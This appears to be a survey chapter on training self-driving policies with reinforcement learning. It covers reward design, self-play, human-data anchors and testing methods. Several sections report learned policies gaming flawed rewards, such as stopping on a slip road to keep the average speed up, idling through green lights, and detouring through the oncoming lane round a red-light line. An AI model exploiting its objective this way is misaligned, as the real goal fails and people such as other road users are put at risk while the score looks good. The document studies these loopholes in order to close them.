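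When the reward is the average speed of all cars, a car can raise it by stopping instead of merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second. If one more car merges at 25, the others slow to 28, and the average speed of all 21 is about 27.9. If it stops on the slip road instead, the others stay at 30 and the average is about 28.6, including the stopped car. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same loophole and points out that the waiting cars' journey times grow without limit while the reward stays high.

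Pan and colleagues tested four flawed rewards for traffic, and three of them made the real outcome worse. The policy could switch abruptly from merging to stopping once its neural network passed a certain size, so a test on a small network may miss a loophole that appears with a larger one. Finer control of acceleration also worsened the real outcome without raising the flawed reward much.

#### Waiting at a green light

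*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports another loophole, found when training policies in CARLA with the reward function from Roach, a popular driving system. The car earned points at every moment for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. The lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green light and collect easy points during the next red one.

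Most of these policies eventually stopped doing this. But the final ones still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to reach them after they turned red, and a passenger would probably mistake this for caution.

### The Tartu policy that went round red lights

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, of the University of Tartu in Estonia, wanted a policy that could eventually drive a real car around the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes their results so far. They trained the policy by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each simulated scene lasted 20 to 40 seconds and put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres wide, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

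The car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint, which were about five seconds' driving apart. It also earned small rewards for moving, staying near the middle of the lane and facing the right way. It lost points for hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road, crossing the stop line at a red light, and accelerating or braking hard. The team varied most of the weights at random and gave the network their values as input, so one network learned to drive both carefully and recklessly. For the tests, they set every weight to its maximum. Even then, a collision at 50 km/h lost the car only about 2.4 points, as much as it earned in 48 seconds of normal progress, though the collision also ended the trip.

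The team trained two networks. The better-studied one, a Transformer, was trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving. It completed an average of 84 per cent of the distance on CARLA's standard test routes, but often ran red lights.

#### Why the cars ran red lights

The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. The car loses points for touching the line while the line is red, but the line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that in about 16 per cent, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, driven round the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty.

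Raising the penalty for crossing the line would not fix this, because the car never crosses it. A larger penalty could even make the detour more attractive compared with driving straight through. The rewards for keeping to the lane were evidently too small to prevent the detour.

In the other 84 per cent of red-light violations, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. Training allowed this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Sisask and colleagues think this difference in scoring caused these violations. Counting all red-light violations would therefore have greatly exaggerated how often the policy used the loophole.

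Gigaflow, the earlier system that inspired the project, seems to have treated traffic lights in much the same way but ran very few red lights, and the team can't explain why. Evidently, a system doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole during training.

#### Stop lines and crosswalks

The policy had no incentive to stop at stop signs. The map recorded stop and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, the team chose not to penalize cars for crossing these lines. The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24 per cent, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

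The team then built 63 scenes in Tartu in which a car on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way despite having priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. It had learned to avoid the other car without using the lines to decide who should go first. Human drivers do use them, so on a real road they might expect the car on the main road to go first.

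When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in the other 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as giving way, but how the pedestrian would feel about it depends on how close the car passes, which the reward did not include. The reward encouraged the car to avoid collisions, but not to give way at crosswalks.

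The red-light detour is a learned strategy, since the team neither wanted nor expected it. Driving through a stop sign at an empty junction is closer to a trade-off, because the team had decided not to penalize it. Both behaviours occurred in simulation, as the team considers the policy too unreliable for real traffic.

### Repairing a reward

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in the scoring, which designers can close by changing what they reward, from loopholes in the simulated world, which they can close by fixing the simulator. The distinction is fuzzy, and the red-light detour could be either kind. The Tartu team could extend the line across the whole road, but they propose adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

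If the proposed penalty applied whenever a car was in the junction on a red light, it would also punish a car that had entered legally on green and was waiting to turn. That car might learn to rush out. The team also suggests a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. They have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way properly at a stop line, so they may have to teach this with human driving data.

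Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's long list of rewards with a much simpler formula:

$$r_t=RC_t\times\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step. Each factor *p* is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it doesn't, so a factor of 0.5 for speeding would halve the reward for that stretch. A collision ends the trip, and *T* deducts one more point for a collision or for running a red light. The whole route is worth 100 points however long it takes, so the car gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

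The new reward gives the policy fewer hints and is harder to learn from. When Jaeger and colleagues updated the network after small batches of experience, the policy trained with the new reward scored 21 on CARLA's driving score, compared with 34 for the old reward's policy. With batches four times as large, the new reward's policy scored 38, while the old reward's policy scored 2 because it got stuck not driving on many routes. With far more training, the new reward's policy reached 64.

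Jaeger and colleagues' reward closes the green-light loophole but appears to fail Knox and colleagues' parking test. A car that crashes halfway along its route collects up to 50 points and loses one, while a parked car collects none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty, *T*, small so that the policy wouldn't be punished early in training for starting to drive. The reward discourages crashing mainly because a crashed car can't earn the remaining 50 points. This works when the car has a safe way to finish the route, but it gives the car no reason to stay parked when the weather is too dangerous for driving.

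Ranking priorities would avoid some of these trade-offs. Abouelazm and colleagues describe reward designs that rank safety above comfort, so that no amount of comfort can compensate for a dangerous manoeuvre. A more flexible version, called a rulebook, ranks some rules above others and can leave the rest unranked. But almost all driving carries some risk. If the smallest increase in risk outweighs any amount of progress, the car should stay parked, so designers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

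Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, and economists have methods for valuing time and damage. This would give designers a basis for the collision penalty they choose, and other people could dispute the figure. Designers would still have to decide whose losses to count, because a crash can injure a cyclist who is not paying for the ride.

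### Learning the reward from people's choices

Most people would struggle to say how many points a close pass should cost, but they can watch two drives and say which is better. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows how to turn such choices into a reward function. Annotators watch two simulated drives, A and B, and pick the one that behaved more ethically. A neural network gives each drive a total reward *R*, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference into a probability:

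$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If both drives have the same reward, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If A's reward is two points higher, the chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward network until its predictions fit the annotators' choices.

Learning a whole reward function this way can take a great many comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designers' formula and learn only a correction to it. They train a policy on the flawed reward and ask whether its drives are better or worse than those of a second, safer policy. When the answers contradict the reward, the method mainly lowers the score of the rejected drive; otherwise it changes the reward as little as possible. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

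In the slip-road example, stopping scored about 28.6 and merging 27.9, so the model would predict only a 33 per cent chance that a person prefers merging. If people consistently choose merging, the correction lowers the score for stopping and blocking the slip road. Lowering it by three points would raise the predicted chance to about 91 per cent.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on a version of this traffic problem. The repaired reward produced better driving than the second policy, which had learned from a few examples of human-like driving. Repairing the reward was also more stable than learning one from scratch, though its advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant in this test. The preferences came from a program that knew the true objective, with some random errors added. Real people might disagree with one another, or miss a stationary car at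 the edge of the screen.

Preferences can also teach a driving style. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used 118 comparisons to learn rewards for aggressive and timid driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses AI for more of the work. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and the system keeps those that best match earlier preferences and trains a policy with each. A second model compares the results, and a person comments on the best one before the next round. Testing this in a racing game puts no pedestrians at risk.

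Other methods skip the reward function and train the policy directly on pairs of possible paths, with one path in each pair marked as better. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that in many situations several paths are feasible and the question is which is most appropriate. The results depend on how informative the pairs are and whether the choices between paths reflect what people want. It is doubtful that they do when an AI model makes the choices to save money, as in one of the methods surveyed. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that training on preferences alone can be unstable, and first trains the policy on expert driving and rule-based scores.

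Who makes the choices also matters. Passengers comparing two rides would notice hard braking but might not notice how close the car came to a cyclist. A reward learned from their answers could then favour close passes, much like a hand-written formula with no term for that distance. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can check a learned reward against the true objective, because nobody has that objective in usable form. But engineers can still calculate whether the learned reward scores a crash higher than staying parked, and how many kilometres per crash it allows.

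## Why cars trained against copies of themselves drive unlike people

Even a reward function with no loopholes can leave open who goes first when two cars meet. Human drivers settle this with rules and habits that they expect others to share. In self-play, where every car in the simulation runs the same policy, the cars may learn to settle it differently.

### The self-play loop

Self-play starts with a neural network with random weights. The simulator fills a street with cars, gives each one a destination and runs a copy of the network in each. Several times a second, each copy receives its own car's observations, such as nearby road edges and the positions and speeds of other cars, and picks a steering and acceleration command. The simulator moves the cars and gives each its own reward. Training then adjusts the network to favour choices that turned out better than expected. The updated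 network goes into every car, and the loop repeats.

In the 2025 experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, the cars drove smoothly after a day of training on a single graphics processor, and 99.8 per cent of them reached their goals in scenes they had not trained on. Nobody had to design harder traffic as the policy improved, because the other cars improved with it.

Self-play is best known from chess and Go, where programs that trained only against themselves became stronger than any human. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, so a program that can beat strong copies of itself also does well against a person with an unfamiliar style. Two drivers, however, usually both want to get past each other without touching, and they need to make compatible choices to do so. A car trained against copies of itself may learn choices that work with those copies but not with human drivers.

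### Two cars at a narrow gap

Suppose the stopped delivery van leaves room for only one car at a time. A car behind the van and an oncoming car reach the gap together, and each can go or yield. The table shows invented rewards, with the reward for the car behind the van first in each pair.

| | Oncoming car yields | Oncoming car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind the van yields | 0, 0 | 8, 10 |
| Car behind the van goes | 10, 8 | −100, −100 |

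The car that yields to a moving car gets slightly less reward because it loses a few seconds. If both yield, neither moves, and if both go, they crash.

Human drivers commonly expect the car behind the van to yield, since the van is blocking its side. This convention is stable because neither car gains by breaking it alone. The car behind the van would lose 100 points by going instead of earning 8 by yielding, and the oncoming car would earn nothing by yielding instead of 10 by going. But the opposite convention, in which the oncoming car always yields, is stable for the same reasons. The two cars earn 18 points in total under either convention, so the reward does not favor the human one.

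Chance decides which convention the policy learns. If the other car yields with probability *q*, going is better than yielding when:

$$10q-100(1-q)>8(1-q),\quad\text{so}\quad q>\frac{108}{118}\approx 0.915$$

An untrained policy chooses at random, so *q* starts near 0.5 for cars on both sides. The policy at first learns to yield on both sides, and random variation eventually pushes one side's yielding rate past 91.5 per cent before the other's. If the oncoming cars reach that rate first, cars behind the van start to do better by going. Once they go regularly, the oncoming cars do best by always yielding, and the policy has settled on the reverse of the human convention.

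This policy causes two problems among human drivers. When the self-driving car is behind the van, it goes, the oncoming human driver also goes, and they crash unless one of them brakes in time. When it is the oncoming car, it stops for a human driver who has already stopped for it, and neither moves. Testing the policy among copies of itself reveals neither problem, however long the test runs.

Real policies can adjust to what the other car does, so the mismatch is usually smaller. But *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points to the same problem in the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, where self-play produced conventions that worked badly with human partners. It adds that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The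 Tartu policy had a milder version of the problem. It gave almost no attention to stop lines when two cars met, and Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among its failures.

### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

The strongest case that self-play can yield safe driving without human data is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025). The team built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The worlds are simple, with eight maps totalling 136 km of road, which the team stretched and mirrored into 128 variants. The policy receives the positions and speeds of other road users directly rather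 than finding them in camera images.

The reward function that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic has nine terms. The car earns points for reaching waypoints and for moving forward. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and straying from the direction or centre of its lane. It also loses a small amount for every moment it spends moving. Several of these terms set conventions that a reward for arriving safely would alone leave open, such as which side of the road to use.

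The team also made the traffic unpredictable. Most of the reward weights vary at random from car to car, and the policy receives the weights of the car it is driving but not those of the others. Some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally can't detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

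In traffic like this, relying on a convention is risky. If one oncoming car in ten goes through the narrow gap regardless, a car behind the van that always goes will lose 1 point on average, while one that always yields will gain 0.8. A car that waits to see what the other car does will do better than either.

Without further training, the Gigaflow policy beat the previous best systems on three standard driving benchmarks, though each of those systems was built for its benchmark. On the benchmark based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The team reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated traffic did something the car could not avoid, such as swerving into it, or because the scene began mid-collision, typically with a pedestrian.

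In a longer test, 50 cars at a time drove around simulated streets with their reward weights set for safety. They averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, which is more than three times the distance Americans drive per police-reported crash. But every car was running the same policy with the same cautious settings, so the figure mainly shows how well copies of that policy drive with each other.

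The benchmarks are better evidence because the other cars in them do not run the Gigaflow policy, although they don't have human drivers either. In the Waymo-based test, these cars followed the recorded paths of real drivers, but a formula for keeping a safe gap controlled their speed. Tests with such traffic can't show how a person would respond to an unexpected manoeuvre.

### Pulling the policy towards human driving

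Adding reward terms until the driving looks natural takes a lot of work, and designers can easily overlook conventions they follow without thinking. In their 2026 experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues gave only plus one for reaching the goal and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. They used a small amount of human driving data to settle choices that this reward doesn't determine.

They first made a human anchor by behaviour cloning, using recordings of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Training adjusted the policy to make this quantity as small as possible:

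$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The second is a penalty for driving differently from the anchor. *o* is what the car observes, τ(*a* | *o*) is the probability the anchor assigns to action *a*, and π(*a* | *o*) is the probability the policy assigns to it. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows when the policy assigns low probability to actions that are likely under the anchor. The weight λ was 0.075. Training averages the penalty over situations the policy gets into, so the anchor also guides the car in situations the recorded drivers never encountered.

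Suppose the anchor gives yielding a 90 per cent probability when the car is behind the van. A policy that also yields 90 per cent of the time incurs no penalty. One that goes 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 1.8, and one that goes 99 per cent of the time, about 3.8. Since both conventions get the same reward, even a weak penalty can steer training towards the human one. This may be why a little human data is enough, although Cornelisse and colleagues say that much remains unclear about how the anchor works.

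The anchor doesn't have to drive well. One made from 30 minutes of recordings reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in 37 per cent of test scenes, while the policy trained with it did so in 97 per cent.

#### What 30 minutes of human driving changed

In the main test, the researchers used 10,000 of Waymo's recorded scenes that they had not used in training. The policy drove one car while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. The researchers counted that car as at fault in a collision if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle.

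| Human driving used for the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data barely changed the collision rate. An imitation model trained on Waymo's whole data set, about 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent.

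The anchor also made the cars leave the road about twice as often. As a result, the share of drives without any failure hardly changed, from 96.7 per cent with no human data to 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes. Leaving the road is better than hitting a car if the verge is empty, but it may not be if there are people on the pavement.

The remaining collisions were milder. The researchers estimated how much each impact changed the car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions without the anchor and 2.0 per cent with it. The second figure represents only about one of 62 collisions, so another test could easily give a different result. The worst impact also fell by half, from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

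In the researchers' videos, cars trained without human data drive through narrow gaps, while those trained with the human-data anchor wait for others to pass, follow at a greater distance and avoid cutting in.

#### Drivers who never react

The main test is seriously limited because the replayed drivers don't react to the car. If a recorded driver went through the narrow gap, the replay goes through it whatever the car does. The test can therefore detect the crash caused by clashing conventions, but it is poor at detecting the standoff, because no replayed driver stops to let the car go first. It also can't show people taking advantage of a car that readily gives way, a problem robotaxi passengers in China have complained about.

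A policy can adapt to traffic that never reacts. When the researchers trained policies against replayed drivers, the at-fault rate in that traffic fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. The same policies had a rate of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves.

The team also picked out the 200 scenes in which the car's path most often crossed those of others. With replayed drivers, the at-fault rate in these scenes was 4.9 per cent without human data, 2.6 per cent with 30 minutes and 2.8 per cent with 3 hours. Self-play with an anchor no longer clearly did better than the imitation model trained on 52 days of driving, which had a rate of 2.7 per cent. The anchor helped less when the other cars reacted by keeping a safe gap. The rate then fell from 3.8 per cent to 2.8 with 30 minutes of human driving and only to 3.6 with 3 hours. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.4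 points, so the drop from 3.8 to 3.6 could be chance.

Besides the 30 minutes of human data, training used roads, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes of real traffic. Such scenes are cheaper to collect than expert driving, but when the researchers used only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent even with the 30-minute anchor.

### Why discounting makes a car hurry

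Cars finished a scene in an average of 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without the anchor and 64 with it. The reward has no term for speed, so something else must be making the cars without the anchor hurry.

It comes largely from discounting, which means counting a reward for less the later it arrives. Instead of simply adding up the rewards, most reinforcement learning maximizes:

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

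Researchers set the discount factor γ slightly below 1, partly because it is hard to tell how much a choice made now contributed to a reward far in the future. Cornelisse and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for each step of a tenth of a second, so the point for reaching the goal loses almost 10 per cent of its value with every second of delay. Arriving at step 38 is worth 0.99³⁸, or about 0.683 points, and arriving at step 64 is worth about 0.526.

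Suppose the car can arrive safely at step 64, or hurry and arrive at step 38 with a probability *p* of crashing just before the goal. A crash loses a point and the chance to reach the goal. Hurrying has the higher return when:

$$0.683(1-p)-0.683p>0.526,\quad\text{so}\quad p<0.115$$

Under the formula, saving 2.6 seconds is therefore worth a crash risk of up to 11.5 per cent. The policy trained with it crashed far less often than that, but the formula still gives speed much more weight than a passenger would.

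A human driver wants to arrive on time but has little reason to save every possible second. Without an anchor, the car's position differed from the recorded human driver's by an average of 13.3 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres to the side, which means it followed roughly the human route but drove much too fast. The anchor reduced these differences to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

Gigaflow's designers ran into the same problem at traffic lights. Their discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3 seconds makes later rewards count for less. If a car's expected reward after the light is 10 points, waiting 60 seconds reduces its value by about 1.8 points. The penalty for crossing on red is at most 1 point, so the car would do better to run the light. A 10-second wait reduces the value by only 0.3 points, so the team limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the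 policy also copes with the much longer red lights in the benchmarks, which it never encountered in training.

### Larger anchors and no anchors

An anchor can also be a much larger model. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used one trained on Waymo's full set of recordings. Their policy is penalized for differing from this model and rewarded for each action to which the model assigns a high probability. They note that rewarding cars only for reaching a goal encourages unnatural acceleration. With the anchor, they could drop the goal reward without worsening the policy's performance.

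Waymo runs a test that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, where a higher score means a closer match. SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model in the comparison. In the 2026 experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, which had a different setup, the 30-minute anchor raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. Most of the improvement may therefore not require a large anchor.

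The two teams also measure the difference from the anchor in opposite directions. SPACeR's penalty swaps τ and π in the sum. If the anchor yields 90 per cent of the time and the policy always yields, SPACeR's divergence is only about 0.1. The other version's divergence is infinite, because the policy never fails to yield and the anchor does so one time in ten. SPACeR's penalty lets a car settle on the most common human choice, while the other version makes it keep some of the variety in human driving.

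The main objection to anchors is that they tie a policy to what the recordings contain. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out that recordings consist mostly of routine driving and include few dangerous merges or near misses. Their system learns without human demonstrations, on real maps filled with randomly generated construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. It also uses population play, which exposes a policy to a variety of partners so that it can't rely on every other car making the same choices, as it can in self-play.

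TerraZero scored highest on two planning benchmarks, one of which focuses on difficult interactions. It also drove on the left in places with left-hand traffic, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. It could learn this because the maps give each lane a direction and the simulator penalizes cars for driving against it.

Applied Intuition, the company behind TerraZero, has also trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of road user its own way of moving and its own reward. Pedestrians lose some points for walking in the road, but not so many that they never jaywalk. Cyclists have a mild incentive to ride near the kerb, and a car's collision penalty doubles if the car hits a pedestrian.

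On an earlier version of Waymo's realism test, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. When the researchers gave all road users the same rewards and the same way of moving, SHRED's score fell to 0.604. Its lead over Gigaflow therefore depended on what the designers knew about how people walk and cycle, which they had built in through the reward function instead of recordings.

Chang and colleagues also report more realistic traffic than earlier self-play methods produced with human anchors, so humanlike driving doesn't require an anchor. But their realism scores are averages over many kinds of movement, so a policy can match human speeds and distances well and still differ from human drivers on which car goes first at a narrow gap.

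### From simulation to public roads

None of the papers on these policies reports a drive on a public road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and they say that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until researchers have transferred the policies to it.

A real car also has to process camera images, which most self-play simulators leave out because drawing them is slow. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used simpler images that were faster to draw. They trained a teacher model by self-play on exact positions, then used it to correct a student model that received images showing cars as plain boxes. Finally, they adapted only the student's perception to real camera images.

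In a photorealistic simulator, the student scored 38.5, and a network of the same design trained on human driving scored 35.7. Rowe and colleagues write that earlier self-play methods showed "promising transfer to real-world driving", but their own tests used benchmarks, not a car in traffic.

PlusAI is closer to commercial use. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software for heavy lorries that draws on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving as well as self-play. To create difficult situations, the company might make 60 per cent of the simulated vehicles change lanes at once. The company says that cooperative behaviour, such as letting another vehicle merge, appears without anyone programming it. However, cooperation among copies is an expected result of self-play, so it does not show that the lorries will cooperate with human drivers.

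The lorries also have a separate safety layer that checks several possible paths before they follow one. PlusAI does not say whether a version trained with self-play has driven on public roads.

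## Detecting unexpected manoeuvres

Tests that run a driving policy only with copies of itself can't reveal that it has learned the wrong convention, so engineers have to compare it with something outside it, such as recorded human drivers or the expectations of people on the road. They can make some of these comparisons before release, but others require the car to drive in real traffic, where an odd manoeuvre may hold up or frighten somebody before engineers detect it.

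### Replaying recorded traffic

A test drive records how everyone on the street moved, and engineers can then test a new version of the policy in a simulation of the same scene. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish open-loop tests, in which the policy plans a path from one recorded moment without feedback, from closed-loop tests, in which the policy drives and receives feedback as it goes.

Open-loop tests need little compute, but they miss errors that build up as the car drives. For example, extra cloning improved LTFv6's planned paths but worsened its driving. Closed-loop replay catches such errors and gives engineers a list of scenes in which the car collided, left the road or failed to reach its destination.

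The weakness of replaying recorded traffic is that the recorded drivers never react to the car. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that this makes those drivers look far more aggressive than they were, while simulated cars that follow a simple formula for keeping a gap accommodate almost any manoeuvre. A policy that barges into traffic might crash in the first kind of test but not in the second, so when the results differ, somebody has to watch the scene.

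Most driving logs also show little interaction between road users. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, found that fewer than 10 per cent of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used collection of logs, involved significant interaction. A good average score can therefore come mostly from uneventful scenes.

One method finds scenes that are harder tests of a driving policy. It uses a prediction model to forecast how everyone in a scene will move, then changes one vehicle's past, for example by swapping in a different short movement, and runs the forecast again. If the other road users' forecast paths change a lot, they depend on that vehicle, and the scene gets a high score. To check the scores, the researchers asked people which of two scenes was more interactive and trained a reward model on the answers. Scores from the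 best version of the method had a correlation of more than 0.82 with the reward model's scores.

A high score means that road users affect one another, not that the car is likely to fail. A Waymo driving alone between cones into a closed lane would probably score low.

### Searching for scenes that make the car fail

Since logs contain few emergencies, engineers also use software to create emergencies. Srinivasan and colleagues trained their motorway car among vehicles that followed fixed rules, then trained a surrounding car to make the motorway car crash. This attacker earned 1 point if only the tested car collided, earned 0.5 if both did, and lost 1 if only the attacker did. The tested car's reward fell, which showed that the attacker had found weaknesses. When the researchers retrained the tested car among attackers, it lasted longer.

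The study was small and gives no crash rates. An attacker can also earn the reward by swerving into the tested car too late for any driver to avoid it, and engineers would learn little about the policy from that crash.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, keep the search tied to real traffic. They built a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, and filled it with traffic that crashes about as often as Michigan drivers do: 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the official data. Some of the simulated drivers then make dangerous moves much more often than real ones would. To correct for this, the method counts each crash by how likely the other drivers' behaviour was:

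$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here *c* is 1 if test *i* ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of the other drivers' behaviour in ordinary traffic, and *q* is its probability in the test. If a driver cuts in at a roundabout once in 10,000 entries on real roads and once in ten in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the car has 50 such crashes in 1,000 simulated entries, its estimated rate on real roads is one per 20,000 entries. The engineers also have 50 recordings to study instead of waiting for one.

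The car under test ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, its estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The search also found odd behaviour that nobody had been looking for. On one small roundabout, the car replanned its path when another vehicle edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of test scenes could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the bug after the team reported it.

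In another case the car stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. It was yielding to a vehicle facing a red light on the cross street, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. The stop would have seemed inexplicable to a passenger, but the engineers could trace it to this known limitation.

Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact position of every object, so the search could not find errors in perception. The results are also weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, since Autoware is mainly a research platform.

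The team also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on the real track, using a dummy car that turned across its path and a dummy child that stepped into the road. The Tesla passed all ten tests. But a car that failed a quarter of such tests would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten in a row, so the trial mainly shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help.

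### Comparing the car with human drivers

Counting collisions doesn't reveal odd driving that causes no crash, so Liu and colleagues also sorted Autoware's behaviour into five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. They set it 14 tasks, such as responding to a cut-in, and it avoided every collision in six. One of the six was stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In most runs, the car waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path, but in a few it set off less than a second after. Both behaviours pass a collision test, but the long wait would annoy the driver behind and the quick start would annoy the pedestrian.

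#### Distance along and across the lane

If a human drove the same scene, engineers can measure how far the car is from the human's position at each moment. A single distance is hard to interpret. A car three metres ahead of the human and 20 cm to the left is a little early, while one 20 cm ahead and three metres to the left is probably in the next lane, but both are about three metres away. It is more useful to split the difference:

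$$e_{\text{along}}=(p-h)\cdot t,\qquad e_{\text{across}}=(p-h)\cdot n$$

Here *p* is the car's position, *h* is the human's position at the same moment, *t* is a unit vector along the lane, and *n* is the direction perpendicular to it. By separating the difference between the two positions into parts along and across the lane, Cornelisse and colleagues could tell that their policy without human data followed a roughly human route but drove it much too fast.

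Both distances penalize reasonable driving that differs from the recording. If the human waited behind the delivery van and the car safely went round it, the distance between their positions grows every second. Some researchers run the scene several times and keep only the attempt closest to the human's driving. This is fairer to a policy with several good options, but it ignores attempts in which the car did something bizarre.

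#### The Waymo realism score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, scores distributions of simulated behaviour. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a real scene and simulate the next eight seconds many times, for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The score depends on how probable the real outcome was according to the simulations. If a real car was doing about 30 km/h after four seconds, an entry scores well on speed when the car was also doing about 30 km/h at that point in many of its simulations.

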